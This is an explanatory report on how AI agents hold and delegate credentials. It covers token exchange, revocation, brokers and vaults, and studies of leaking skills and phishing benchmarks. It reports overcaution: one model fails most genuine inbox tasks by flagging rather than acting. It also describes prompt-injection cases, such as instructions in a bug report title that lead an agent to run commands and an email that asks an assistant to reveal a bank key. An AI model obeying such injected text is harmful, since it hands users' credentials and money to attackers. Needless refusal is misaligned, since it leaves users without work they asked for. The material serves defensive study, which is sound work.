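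A careless token request can grant permissions nobody intended. If a client requests one token for several services, the request covers every listed scope at every listed service. Suppose the assistant needs to read mail and send a payment, so it requests `read` and `send` at both the mail server and the bank. If both services use those scope names, the token also lets it send mail and read the bank account. Using a separate token for each service avoids this.

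Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at each step. South contrasts it with macaroons and Biscuits, two token formats that let the holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting anyone. The bills agent could add the conditions "payee: the utility company" and "at most 84 euros" and pass the token to the payment agent. Adding a condition to a macaroon changes its signature in a way that the next holder cannot undo, so the payment agent can add further conditions but cannot remove these. The bank must be able to interpret the conditions, and South notes that the work of fitting such tokens into existing web standards is unfinished.

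Narrowing offline saves time, which matters if agents create sub-agents every few seconds, but it leaves the issuer with no record of how many narrowed copies exist or who holds them.

### Why revoking the first grant may not stop the last agent

Suppose each token in the chain lasts an hour. The assistant gets its token at 10:00, the bills agent at 10:10 and the payment agent at 10:20. At 10:25 the user becomes suspicious and revokes the assistant's access. The authorization server cancels the assistant's token, but the payment agent's token still works. The payment agent can keep sending orders until 11:20, 20 minutes after the assistant's token would have expired on its own.

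Jones and colleagues define token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The server may consider the old token's expiry time when it sets the new one. It may also revoke the new token when the old one is revoked, but the standard leaves that to each implementation.

The simplest remedy is to use short-lived tokens. One of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts 60 seconds. If both sub-agents had such tokens and no other way to renew them, the payment agent would lose access within two minutes of the revocation. The bills agent could use its last token for up to a minute and, just before it expired, obtain one more one-minute token for the payment agent. Refresh tokens would remove this limit. Under the standard, servers are expected to issue them only rarely in an exchange, but may do so where an agent must keep working after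 the original credential has expired.

Services can also notify each other of revocations. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol for sending security events from one system to others almost immediately. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a service that receives such a signal must stop accepting the revoked authorization without undue delay. However, subscribing to the signals is optional, so the rule binds only the services that subscribe.

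Tokens that agents have narrowed offline are the hardest to revoke, because the issuer has no list of the copies. South calls revocation in such delegation chains a largely unsolved problem and proposes limiting how many times a credential can be used. A token good for a single payment limits the loss to that payment, even if revocation comes late. The bank then has to keep a record of the tokens it has already accepted, which is more work than checking an expiry time.

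Even a revocation that reaches everyone may be incomplete. South distinguishes cancelling an agent's current access from removing its identity and entitlements. If the bank cancels a compromised agent's tokens but keeps the agent on its list of trusted actors, the agent may be able to obtain new tokens.

### A signed grant in place of a shared key

Delegation requires a user who hands over rights. Many company agents have no such user, so companies usually resort to a shared API key. Carleton explains that the employee who creates an agent typically isn't authorized to issue credentials at the bank or the document store, so nobody issues a separate credential for each agent.

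The Workload Authorization Grant, Carleton's draft, is meant to replace that key. A property company might run forty agents on a hosted platform, one for each building, with each agent paying its building's electricity bill from the company's account.

1. An administrator at the property company registers the platform with the bank's authorization server, once. The entry ties the company to an issuer, a signing service that the platform runs for this customer and no other. It also maps properties of agents to permissions, for example "agents with the role bill-payer may create payments". The bank's server downloads the issuer's public keys, so nobody has to copy a secret from one firm to another.
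2. A building manager creates an agent on the platform. The platform gives it a permanent identifier. Neither the bank nor the administrator has to do anything.
3. When the agent needs the bank, the platform's issuer signs a short statement with the agent's identifier, its properties, the intended recipient and an expiry time. In the draft's example, the properties include a display name, a group, a role and a chat channel, and the statement expires after five minutes.
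4. The agent presents the statement to the bank's authorization server, which checks the signature against that issuer's keys. The server must accept an agent it has never seen before, provided a trusted issuer vouches for it.
5. The server issues a short-lived access token for the service the agent named. It may not issue a refresh token.
6. The bank's payment interface consults the mapping and decides whether the agent's properties allow the payment.

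The platform signs the grant, and the bank decides the permissions using a mapping that an administrator controls. Carleton states that having a property is not in itself authorization, but the platform still has a good deal of influence over the permissions because it supplies the properties. Anyone who can assign the role "bill-payer" on the platform can, in effect, give an agent access to the company's money. The draft does not yet specify who may assign roles, and its section on properties is mostly a list of things still to be written.

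If forty agents share one key, the bank's log shows the same name for all of them, and the company cannot stop one agent without changing the key for the rest. Under the draft, the agents hold no permanent secret that a thief could copy, and the bank can log each agent's identifier. To retire one agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. If statements last five minutes and access tokens ten, the retired agent loses access within fifteen minutes.

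Theft remains possible on a smaller scale. Anyone who has the signed statement can use it, and in the simplest version the authorization server does not authenticate the sender. A thief who copies a statement has up to five minutes to exchange it for an access token. Carleton lists proof that the sender is the rightful holder among the draft's open issues. The platform also has no signal yet for telling the bank that it has permanently retired an agent.

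The draft does not help the household assistant, because it covers only agents acting on their own behalf. Carleton intends the design to work with tokens in which the agent is the actor and a user is the subject, but leaves the details to future documents. The draft is at version 00, dated 3 August 2026. It is an individual proposal that does not represent Anthropic's position, and it leaves open whether such a document should exist.

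### How far a compromised sub-agent can reach

Software frameworks for building agents provide very little of this by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined four widely used systems under the strict assumption that an attacker fully controls what the model writes. Even then, a well-governed system must keep the agent within the authority delegated to it.

They test this against four threats. The first two are the confused deputy, as with the forged bill, and the reuse of a stolen token, as with the compromised mail server. Third, injected text may lead an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task does not need. Fourth, an attacker may take over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task requires.

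Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these threats. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, meet none of them by default and are open to all four threats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does somewhat better because its audience rule partly protects against reuse of stolen tokens, though not against the other three threats. The paper rates MCP against the requirements twice, once alongside the frameworks and once alongside other standards.

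| Requirement | MCP, rated with the frameworks | MCP, rated with other standards |
|---|---|---|
| Every step traces back to a human grant | Partial | Partial |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A token works only for its rightful holder | Partial | Partial |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial | No |
| Revocations promptly reach the points that enforce them | Partial | No |
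| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | Partial |
| Code outside the model decides on access | Partial | Partial |

The two ratings differ on three of the eight requirements, and the paper does not explain why. This shows how much such ratings depend on judgement. In both ratings, MCP has no mechanism for narrowing authority from one agent to the next.

The methods also differed from system to system. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the language model, to test what the framework would permit rather than what a model would do. For CrewAI and AutoGen they read the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification. The results apply to particular versions and to default settings. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Dantuluri and Sundi found that someone has to add the missing checks, which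 a developer can do.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that grants no more access than the old one and that only the receiving agent can use. It checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model, and a revocation takes effect all the way down the chain of delegation. The broker blocked all four threats in the tests, withstood eleven attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity, which the design assumes cannot happen. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is not a reason to avoid such a broker.

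A test of 2,000 random delegation scenarios, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, measured the damage a compromised sub-agent could do. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions when agents passed on a single broad token, compared with an average of 1.5 when they used the broker.

These two numbers follow almost entirely from the set-up. The broad token permits everything by definition, so the first number is the size of the environment. The second is the average size of the tasks in the scenarios. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this, and put more weight on the finding that what the sub-agent can do stays the same when the environment grows. That is a real advantage, and the test confirms that the broker enforces the limits it receives. The test cannot show how narrow those limits would be in practice, because the scenarios specify each task exactly. In real use,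 someone has to work out which permissions "pay the electricity bill" requires. The test used no live model, and nobody has yet built the broker into any of the frameworks. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

Narrow permissions also don't prevent misuse that stays within them, so the broker can stop a confused deputy only if the attacker wants something outside the grant. Suppose the forged bill deceives the assistant before it delegates anything. The assistant requests a token that allows only one payment of 84 euros to the account number in the bill. The broker issues the token, the assistant passes it to the payment agent, and the payment agent uses it to pay the attacker.

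## How stored credentials reach the model's context

An attacker who succeeds with the forged bill gets the money but no credential. He has to deceive the assistant again to get a second payment, and he can't do that if the user switches it off. An attacker who has copied the bank token doesn't need the assistant, because he can send payment orders from his own computer until the token expires or someone revokes it.

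### Using, reading and seeing a credential

When people say that an agent "has" a credential, they may mean that the agent can make other software use it, that the agent's own code can read it, or that it is in the model's context.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare in which a separate program runs beside the agent and holds all the keys. The agent sends this program a request without a key, and the program adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can reach the program but not the keys. In the electricity example, he could not take the token away with him, but he could still order payments for as long as the agent ran and the program allowed the orders.

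Often the agent's code can also read the credential. The token sits in a file or in an environment variable (a named setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts), and any program running under the user's account can read it. An attacker who gets code onto the machine, for instance inside a software package that the user installs, can therefore take the credential even if no model has ever received it. *Agent Authenticator* lists a case from 2025 in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious versions also started AI coding tools that they found there and used them to search for secrets.

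An attacker doesn't have to run any code to steal a credential that is in the model's context. He can try to use injected text to make the model write it somewhere he can see, such as a reply, an email or a web address that the agent opens. The model provider also receives the credential, and anyone who can read the stored conversation can see it. The attacker gets a copy that works elsewhere, just as he would by reading the file, but he can get it from many more places.

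An agent that can open files can move a credential into the context with a single tool call. If the model requests a settings file that contains a token, the host adds the whole file to the context, including the token. The exact scope of a security promise therefore matters. Meta says its assistant Muse can use passwords without seeing them, but that alone does not establish whether other programs running beside the agent can read them.

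### The five-stage chain

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the path from first exposure to lasting damage into five stages. With the electricity bill, it could go like this:

1. **Introduction.** A reusable secret enters a message, a prompt, a source file or a tool's configuration. The payment tool reports that it isn't logged in, and the user pastes an access key for the bank into the chat.
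2. **Propagation.** Software duplicates the secret. The host saves the conversation, a log records the tool call, and the assistant writes the key into its long-term memory for next time.
3. **Trigger.** Injected text, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse. A week later, an email tells any assistant reading it to include the bank key in its reply.
4. **Execution.** The key authorizes a harmful action. The attacker uses it to send a payment.
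5. **Persistence.** The key keeps working outside the agent. The user deletes the conversation, and the attacker sends another payment.

Kenney and colleagues argue that good design can eliminate introduction and propagation, because if no reusable secret enters the context or the files that the agent's code can read, most of the places that would copy a secret never receive one. This does not solve execution, since an agent without any secret can still carry out an authorized but destructive operation. All five authors work at Corvic AI, which makes a vault for keeping keys out of an agent's reach, so they have an interest in the argument for keeping secrets away from the agent, though it holds for any design that does so.

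The chain describes the theft of a secret through the model's context better than theft directly from disk. The malicious Nx packages stole secrets directly from stored files, with no intermediate copies and no deceived model. A developer who removes every secret from the context but leaves the files readable is still exposed to this kind of theft.

### Routes into the context

In the simplest case, a user pastes a key into a chat and knows it is there. A developer can add a key less visibly by writing it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the host sends to the model with every call. The key is then part of every user's conversation.

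Tool configuration is a less direct route. The host usually reads a tool server's key from a configuration file and passes it on without showing it to the model, but the key enters the context if the agent opens the file, perhaps to find out why a tool won't start. Many keys are stored this way. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on API keys or similar long-lived tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid.

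Environment files, typically named `.env`, store a program's settings in plain text, often including its keys. An agent asked to repair a program has good reason to open one. *Caging the Agents* describes an audit that found keys in environment files, in scripts that run when a user opens a terminal, and in configuration files that every account on the machine could read.

A secret can also arrive in output that nobody expected to contain one. *SlotGuard* (2026) reports a case from an audit of agent session logs. While debugging, an agent listed the programs running on the machine. One entry showed the full command line that had started an experiment, including a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as a fallback value. The host added the listing to the transcript, which it sends to the model provider. Many secret scanners look for a key standing alone or for a pattern such as `api_key=`,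 so they could easily miss one inside a longer shell expression.

Error messages can also expose a key to the model. Some services require the key in the web address. Kenney and colleagues found this when a test call to FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, failed because their software had sent the key in a header instead. If a call to such a service fails and the error message repeats the full address, the host passes the key to the model with the message.

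### Copies of a secret

The most direct count of copied credentials comes from *Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for recording what coding agents do. It searched 45 of one developer's real sessions from April to October 2026 for strings that look like credentials and found them in 1,326 of 102,233 records. Of these, 44 were prompts written by the human, 654 were messages from the agent, and 628 were arguments that the agent passed to tools, so the agent produced about 97% of them.

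The broad search also matched anything resembling a password setting, so some of those strings were probably harmless. A stricter search for known token formats found 208 matches but only five distinct tokens, so each appeared about 42 times on average. A handful of secrets can therefore spread widely, though one developer's habits may be unusual and the counts do not show how each token first got in.

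Logs collect secrets even when the model never repeats them. According to *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), CoralOS, a platform for agents that trade services, put each agent's secret in the web address of its connection and logged those addresses by default. In a test, the researchers used a second leak, a log entry in which the agent process had printed its own environment variables. They obtained a secret from it 138 milliseconds after a session began, which gave them full access to the agent's session.

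In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tracked fake credentials through OpenClaw and two related agent platforms. These platforms run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, messages and accounts. Before each task, the researchers put fake credentials with unique markers in the agent's workspace. Afterwards, a program searched for the markers in nine output channels, including the agent's reply, outgoing messages, memory and the platform's log.

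In 146 of the 406 tasks, the risk was that a credential would leave the place where it belonged. Attacks in this group succeeded between 4.8% of the time, for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw, and 67.8%, for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. Newer models have since replaced both, so the range is better evidence of how much the choice of model and platform matters than of current risk. Some tasks tested whether a credential from earlier in a long conversation would appear in later work, and others whether it would pass between agents that share a workspace. In one category, a harmless request led the agent to read its own log and repeat the secrets it found there.

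Blocking one route for leaks sometimes opened another. SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, makes the agent send notifications through a structured tool call with a required field for the message text. On the credential tasks, GPT-5.4's leak rate fell from 67.8% on OpenClaw to 14.4% on SeClaw, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.2% to 41.1%. Niu and colleagues suggest that Gemini had redacted secrets in free text on OpenClaw but put the real values into SeClaw's required fields.

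A user who deletes the message with the bank key removes only one copy. The host's log, the assistant's memory, a script the agent wrote and a message it sent to a payment agent may each hold another, and some of these are on other companies' machines. Scanning will not find every copy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that scanners examine stored files, while agents can leak secrets through short-lived output that nobody saves in a form scanners can check. It also notes a lack of benchmarks that measure such leaks under realistic conditions.

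The user has to revoke the key at the service that issued it, because deleting it anywhere else leaves other copies working. In October 2026 an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, and may have exposed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys that users had saved in its hosted console. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains that deleting a key from the console does not revoke it. A spending limit in the console doesn't help, because a thief's requests go directly to the provider. OpenCode told the affected 1.4% of console users to revoke their keys with each provider. It has not said that anyone copied a key, although some users report charges they did not run up, in one case $1,700.

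### Agent skills that leak credentials

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how credentials leak from agents' add-ons. A skill is a package that equips an agent for a task, such as reading a calendar. It contains instructions in ordinary language, which the host adds to the model's context, and usually scripts that the agent can run. In many frameworks, those scripts run on the user's machine with the agent's access to files and environment variables.

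The study had four steps.

1. **Sampling.** Chen and colleagues recorded all 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, as of 12 February 2026. They drew a stratified random sample of 17,022.
2. **Static scan.** A keyword search set aside 8,343 skills that never mentioned credentials. For the others, programs checked whether the instructions combined a credential with an action such as "send" or "log", and whether the code passed a secret to a function that prints, stores or transmits data. This left 3,156 candidates.
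3. **Sandbox runs.** An agent, Claude Code, ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and, where the skill called for them, its arguments. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the content it processed. The researchers kept a skill if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attack run, which left 1,427.
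4. **Manual labelling.** Three researchers compared what each skill was supposed to do with what it did. If a skill openly sent a key to the service it was meant to use, they labelled it benign, as they did for 907 skills.

They found 520 skills that leaked credentials, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. They attributed 437 of these skills to careless developers and judged 83 to be malicious. The careless group accounted for 1,371 issues, which are broken down in the table below. A skill can appear in more than one row.

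| Where the developer exposed the credential | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, logs and service responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Source code, documentation or configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Command lines and web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Command history, temporary files and caches | 5 | 5 |

The study's most quoted figure, that logging causes 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, comes from the first row. That percentage covers only the issues introduced by careless developers. Logging accounts for 59% of all 1,708 issues, which include those in malicious skills.

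Developers often print values while testing and sometimes forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program on the user's machine, a token printed this way appears in a terminal window. Agent frameworks capture the same output and add it to the model's context. One skill for Google's office applications printed both the access token and the refresh token after login. Anyone who could question the agent could then ask for the tokens, and the researchers confirmed that injected text could extract them too. If the electricity assistant used a payment skill with such a line, the bank token would enter the model's context after the first login, even though the host had kept it out until then.

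In 397 of the 520 skills, the leak could be identified only by examining both the instructions and the code. For example, a malicious weather skill offered forecasts in its description, while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of the cases where the source code contained a secret. They infer that coding assistants may be spreading the habit of putting secrets in code, but the 72% figure is weak evidence for this because they do not report how common such signs are among skills that leak nothing.

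According to Chen and colleagues, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) were exploitable during normal execution. The other 54 had secrets in their published code but did not leak any while running. "Normal execution" is a generous description for at least 183 of the 466, which leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs. By the study's own labelling, 237 skills leaked that rarely in ordinary runs and also leaked in at least one attack run, which leaves 283 that leaked in two or more ordinary runs. The tests used fake credentials, so they show that leaks were possible but do not count real thefts.

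After the researchers reported their findings, the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with secrets in the code. But people share skills by copying whole repositories, and these copies, called forks, do not update automatically when the original changes. The same secrets remained in more than 50 independent forks. The paper calls these secrets active but describes no test of whether the services still accept them. If a developer also revoked the key, the copies of that key are harmless.

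The sample represents SkillsMP well, but only that marketplace on a single day. It does not measure how many people use the affected skills. If users mostly install a few popular, well-maintained skills, far less than 3.1% of actual use involves a leak, but a single carelessly written skill with many users could push that share above 3.1%. The true share of leaking skills may also be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis traced secrets only within single functions in Python and JavaScript, and each sandbox had a two-minute limit. Chen and colleagues regard the capture of printed output as a property of agent frameworks in general, which is plausible, but they tested only one framework.

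### Two thefts in 2026

Cline, another maker of a coding agent, lost control of a credential that its AI system could not read. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the company set up an automatic process in which Claude sorted new bug reports and requests on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit one, and the model could run shell commands. This process had no access to the token for publishing Cline's software on npm, a public registry of software packages. However, it shared a file cache with the nightly release process, which had access to the token.

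An attacker could therefore put instructions in the title of a report and get the model to run commands that planted altered files in the cache. The release process would load those files that night and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing token. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the process within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked showed no active tokens.

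On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. The version was available for about eight hours. Cline says the addition was not malicious and that the intruder accessed no user data.

The model, the platform's setup and ordinary software all contributed. A model that reliably ignored instructions in bug reports would have blocked this route, but no one could count on that, and Cline likens the arrangement to giving every GitHub user shell access. The shared cache would have been a weakness with any program that ran strangers' commands. Finally, a person deleted the wrong token. Cline describes how an attacker could have reached the token but does not establish how this one did.

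The other theft apparently required no mistake by a model. In June 2025, Context.ai launched an office product with agents that could act in users' other applications. In March 2026, the company discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the intruder probably took some users' OAuth tokens. At least one employee of Vercel, a web-hosting company, had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings permitted. The intruder appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which the company uses for mail and documents.

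From there, Vercel (2026) reports, the intruder took over the employee's Vercel account and decrypted customers' environment variables, except those marked as sensitive. Neither company mentions injected text or a secret in a model's context. The fault lay with the platform that lost the tokens, a grant far broader than making documents required, and the settings that let one employee approve it. OAuth kept the employee's password from Context.ai, but the token gave enough access that the intruder didn't need the password.

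Vercel warned its customers to replace the exposed secrets before deleting their projects or accounts, because the secrets might still give access to their production systems after the deletion.

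## Who decides where a credential may be sent

An attacker who cannot break into any machine can still ask for a credential. This is phishing, which normally targets people but can also target an assistant. Suppose the forged bill, instead of giving a new account number, asks the user to confirm the payment and links to a copy of the bank's login page. The assistant knows the user's bank password because the user once pasted it into the chat. If the assistant types the password into that page, the attacker gets it.

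Destination binding is a rule, applied by the sender, that a credential goes only to the service it belongs to. In an audience check, the receiving service rejects a token made for a different service. This check cannot protect a password, which has no audience field, so the password's safety depends on whoever decides where to type it.

### Password managers compare addresses

A password manager, which stores passwords and fills them into websites, makes this decision by comparing text. It saves a web address with each password and checks the address of the open page against it. The strictest useful comparison covers the whole origin, meaning the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number.

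In practice, password managers usually apply a looser rule. By default, 1Password offers a login anywhere on the same website, so a password saved at appleid.apple.com also appears at developer.apple.com. It even appears at icloud.com, which belongs to the same company. Users can restrict a login to the exact host. Bitwarden's *Using URIs* describes a similar default and a strict option. Bitwarden's browser extension also warns users before it fills a password saved for an encrypted page into an unencrypted one.

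The looser rule allows the credential to be sent to any page under the bank's domain, including one on a forgotten subdomain that an attacker has taken over. It still blocks the link in the forged bill, because a domain with one changed letter is a different string. A perfect copy of the bank's page does not help the attacker, since the program does not check what the page looks like.

A person can defeat a password manager's protection by copying the password and pasting it into the fake page. NIST's digital identity guidelines therefore do not count passwords as phishing-resistant. To qualify, a login protocol must keep secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", which requires cryptography. Passkeys meet this standard because the browser picks the key according to the site's verified domain name, and the site receives only a signature, never the private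 key.

An agent that holds a password and decides whether a page is genuine by reading it relies entirely on its own judgment. *LoginTrap* (2026) points out that the agent must first decide whether the user's task requires a login at all, and an attacker can target this earlier decision. For example, if the user asked the agent to pay a bill, the attacker's email can present the login as a step in paying it.

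### Seven models and a set of fake login pages

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge where to send credentials. It uses 15 invented services, including banks, shops and health services, each with an official domain, a login page and account data. Every phishing scenario has a genuine counterpart with the same service and style of request. All scenarios run in a local simulator, where the agent sees each page's address, text and form fields and can open pages and submit forms.

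The phishing pages gave themselves away in one of eight ways:

- a misspelled domain
- the right name with a different ending
- a bare numeric address
- look-alike characters in the domain
- the service's name placed under an unrelated domain
- branding that did not match the host
- a certificate warning
- the correct host over an unencrypted connection

Ahmed and colleagues counted a leak whenever the agent submitted any of the user's account data to such a page, regardless of how its output described its actions. On the genuine pages, they counted a failure if the agent submitted no form.

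In one setting, the user gave the agent a web address and asked it to log in there. In the other, the agent had all the user's account data and had to sort an inbox. One message requested a login that the user had not asked for.

| Model | Leaked when asked to log in | Genuine login not done | Leaked while sorting an inbox | Genuine inbox task not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
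| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

The last three figures for Llama are averages of the rates that the paper gives for different wordings of the request.

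The leak rates in the table somewhat understate how often agents leak credentials without security guidance, because they average over runs with and without it. When the agents had no guidance and the user asked them to log in, the rates ranged from 31.2% for Sonnet 5 to 86.5% for Qwen. In some scenarios, a second page after the login asked for identity and payment details, and agents that had submitted the password filled in that page too.

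Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most striking change between the two settings. Its leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its failure rate on genuine tasks rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Much of the apparent safety came from not acting, since an agent that never submits anything cannot leak. Still, "failure" is a harsh word here, because the user had asked only for a sorted inbox, and many people would want an assistant to check with them before logging in to their bank. An agent that tells the user about a message gets the same score as one that ignores it.

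The user's wording had a similar effect. When users asked for a login in neutral terms, GPT-5-mini leaked credentials in 59.9% of phishing cases and completed every genuine login. When they asked it to check the address first, it leaked them in only 9.4% of phishing cases but failed to complete 46.9% of genuine logins. Opus 4.8 leaked credentials less often when the request was urgent (25.0%) than when it was neutral (44.3%), perhaps because urgency is a familiar sign of phishing.

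### What the official domain changes

In some runs, the models received the service's official domain and an instruction to compare it with the page's domain before entering a password. When the user asked for a login, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% without this guidance to 22.4% with it, and its failure rate on genuine pages fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. Gemini leaked far less but failed slightly more often on genuine pages, while Llama still leaked in 71.9% of cases and failed on genuine pages three times as often as it did without guidance. General advice to act safely changed no model's leak rate by more than eight percentage points, and Opus 4.8 leaked more with it.

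Both measures can improve together because the official domain gives the model a reason to proceed when the address matches and to stop when it doesn't. Without the domain, the model can only guess whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the bank, and guessing more cautiously makes it reject more genuine logins. The test does not separate the effect of the domain from that of the instruction, since the agents always received both or neither.

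Almost every model did worst on unencrypted pages. When the user asked for a login, the seven models submitted credentials in 81% to 94% of these cases. Opus 4.8 did so in 90.6%, compared with 9.4% for misspelled domains. Excluding unencrypted pages would lower Sonnet 5's overall leak rate from 19.9% to about 10%, and Opus 4.8's from 31.2% to about 23%.

Unencrypted phishing pages probably account for most of the leaks that remained after Claude models received the official domain. One phishing page in eight was unencrypted, so a model that leaked credentials on all of those and no others would score 12.5%. With the domain and the instruction, Sonnet 5 scored 12.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 12.0%.

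How far the models are at fault is debatable. They were told to compare domains, and on the unencrypted pages the domain was correct. The danger is also different. The page may well be the bank's own, but anyone on the network between the agent and the bank can read the password or replace the page. The benchmark therefore accepts only the official host over a valid encrypted connection.

### Finding the right page after spotting the wrong one

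If a phishing email concerns a bill the user really has to pay, a good assistant should ignore the link and go to the utility company's own site. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 672 phishing messages about genuine pending tasks. The agent could find the right destination either as a full login address in its stored account data or as a domain name in an older, genuine email. It succeeded if it logged in at the right place and sent nothing to the wrong one.

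Success rates ranged from zero for Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini, which also leaked in 10.4% of cases. GPT-5-mini succeeded much more often with the full address (38.1%) than with the domain in an old email (17.3%). A written policy of releasing data only to the official domain raised Gemini's success rate from 2.2% to 34.4% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's.

Opus 4.8 scored zero because it leaked nothing in these cases. In the wider set, it flagged the request in 722 of the 768 scenarios. That may be the best response for a bank login, but it leaves the user to complete the task.

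Ahmed and colleagues did not test any model from the Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, and two of their seven models are small open-weight ones, so the rates are poor evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The benchmark's scoring method supports a safer conclusion. A short piece of code that checks for the service's official host and a valid encrypted connection gets every case right, because the benchmark uses those same checks to define the right answer. If that code had run between the agent and the network, no model in the test could have leaked a password to a fake page.

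### Letting a broker attach the credential

A broker is a program outside the model that holds credentials and attaches them to requests. Some products call it a vault or a credential proxy. For the electricity payment, it could work like this:

1. The user registers the bank once. The broker stores the access token, the one host that may receive it and the part of the request where it belongs.
2. The model learns only that a connection called "bank" exists.
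3. To pay the bill, the model writes a tool call that names the connection, the operation, the payee and the amount.
4. The broker looks up "bank" and checks that the request is going to the stored host.
5. If it is, the broker adds the token and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
6. The broker passes the bank's reply back to the model without the token.

If the forged email leads the assistant to a copy of the bank's site, the broker has no credential for that host and attaches nothing. The token is not sent even if the model is completely deceived. The destination is instead decided when the credential is registered, so someone has to enter the right host then.

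Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a broker of this kind for agents on the company's platform. The agent's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, contains a meaningless placeholder instead of the key. When a request leaves the sandbox, the platform replaces the placeholder with the real key if the destination is on a list of allowed hosts. Developers can instead allow all hosts, though Anthropic strongly recommends against it.

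A key can leak even when it is sent only to an allowed host. By default, the platform replaces the placeholder both in the request's headers, where most services expect a key, and in its body, which often contains text the agent has been working on. Suppose the key belongs to a note-taking service and injected text causes the agent to write the placeholder into a shared note. The request goes to an allowed host, so the platform inserts the real key, and everyone with access to the note can read it. Restricting replacement to headers prevents this.

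Another gap, which Anthropic documents, is that credentials are substituted only in outgoing requests. If a service exchanges the key for a session token, that token comes back into the sandbox in readable form. The developer should therefore make the exchange outside the sandbox and store the resulting token in the vault.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, has a similar proxy that adds credentials to encrypted requests and forwards unencrypted ones without them. This fixed rule covers the case in which the models in CredLeakBench did worst, but only for credentials the proxy manages. If the agent finds a password elsewhere and puts it in an unencrypted request, the proxy does not remove it.

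Many websites offer no interface for programs, so an agent has to use the login page. 1Password has built a version of its password manager for such logins, and it works with Claude. When Claude needs to log in, 1Password shows the user which login it is requesting, and the user can approve, refuse or choose a different one. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, 1Password then checks whether any secret is still visible on the page.

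The approval prompt also lets the user search for a login that 1Password did not suggest. This is convenient when a company has changed its web address, but security then depends partly on the user's vigilance again. Passkeys would remove that dependence, but the integration does not yet support them.

All these designs require that the agent have no access to another copy of the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) classifies such brokers as a form of credential separation and notes that the method depends on every use of a credential passing through the broker.

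### The Corvic experiments

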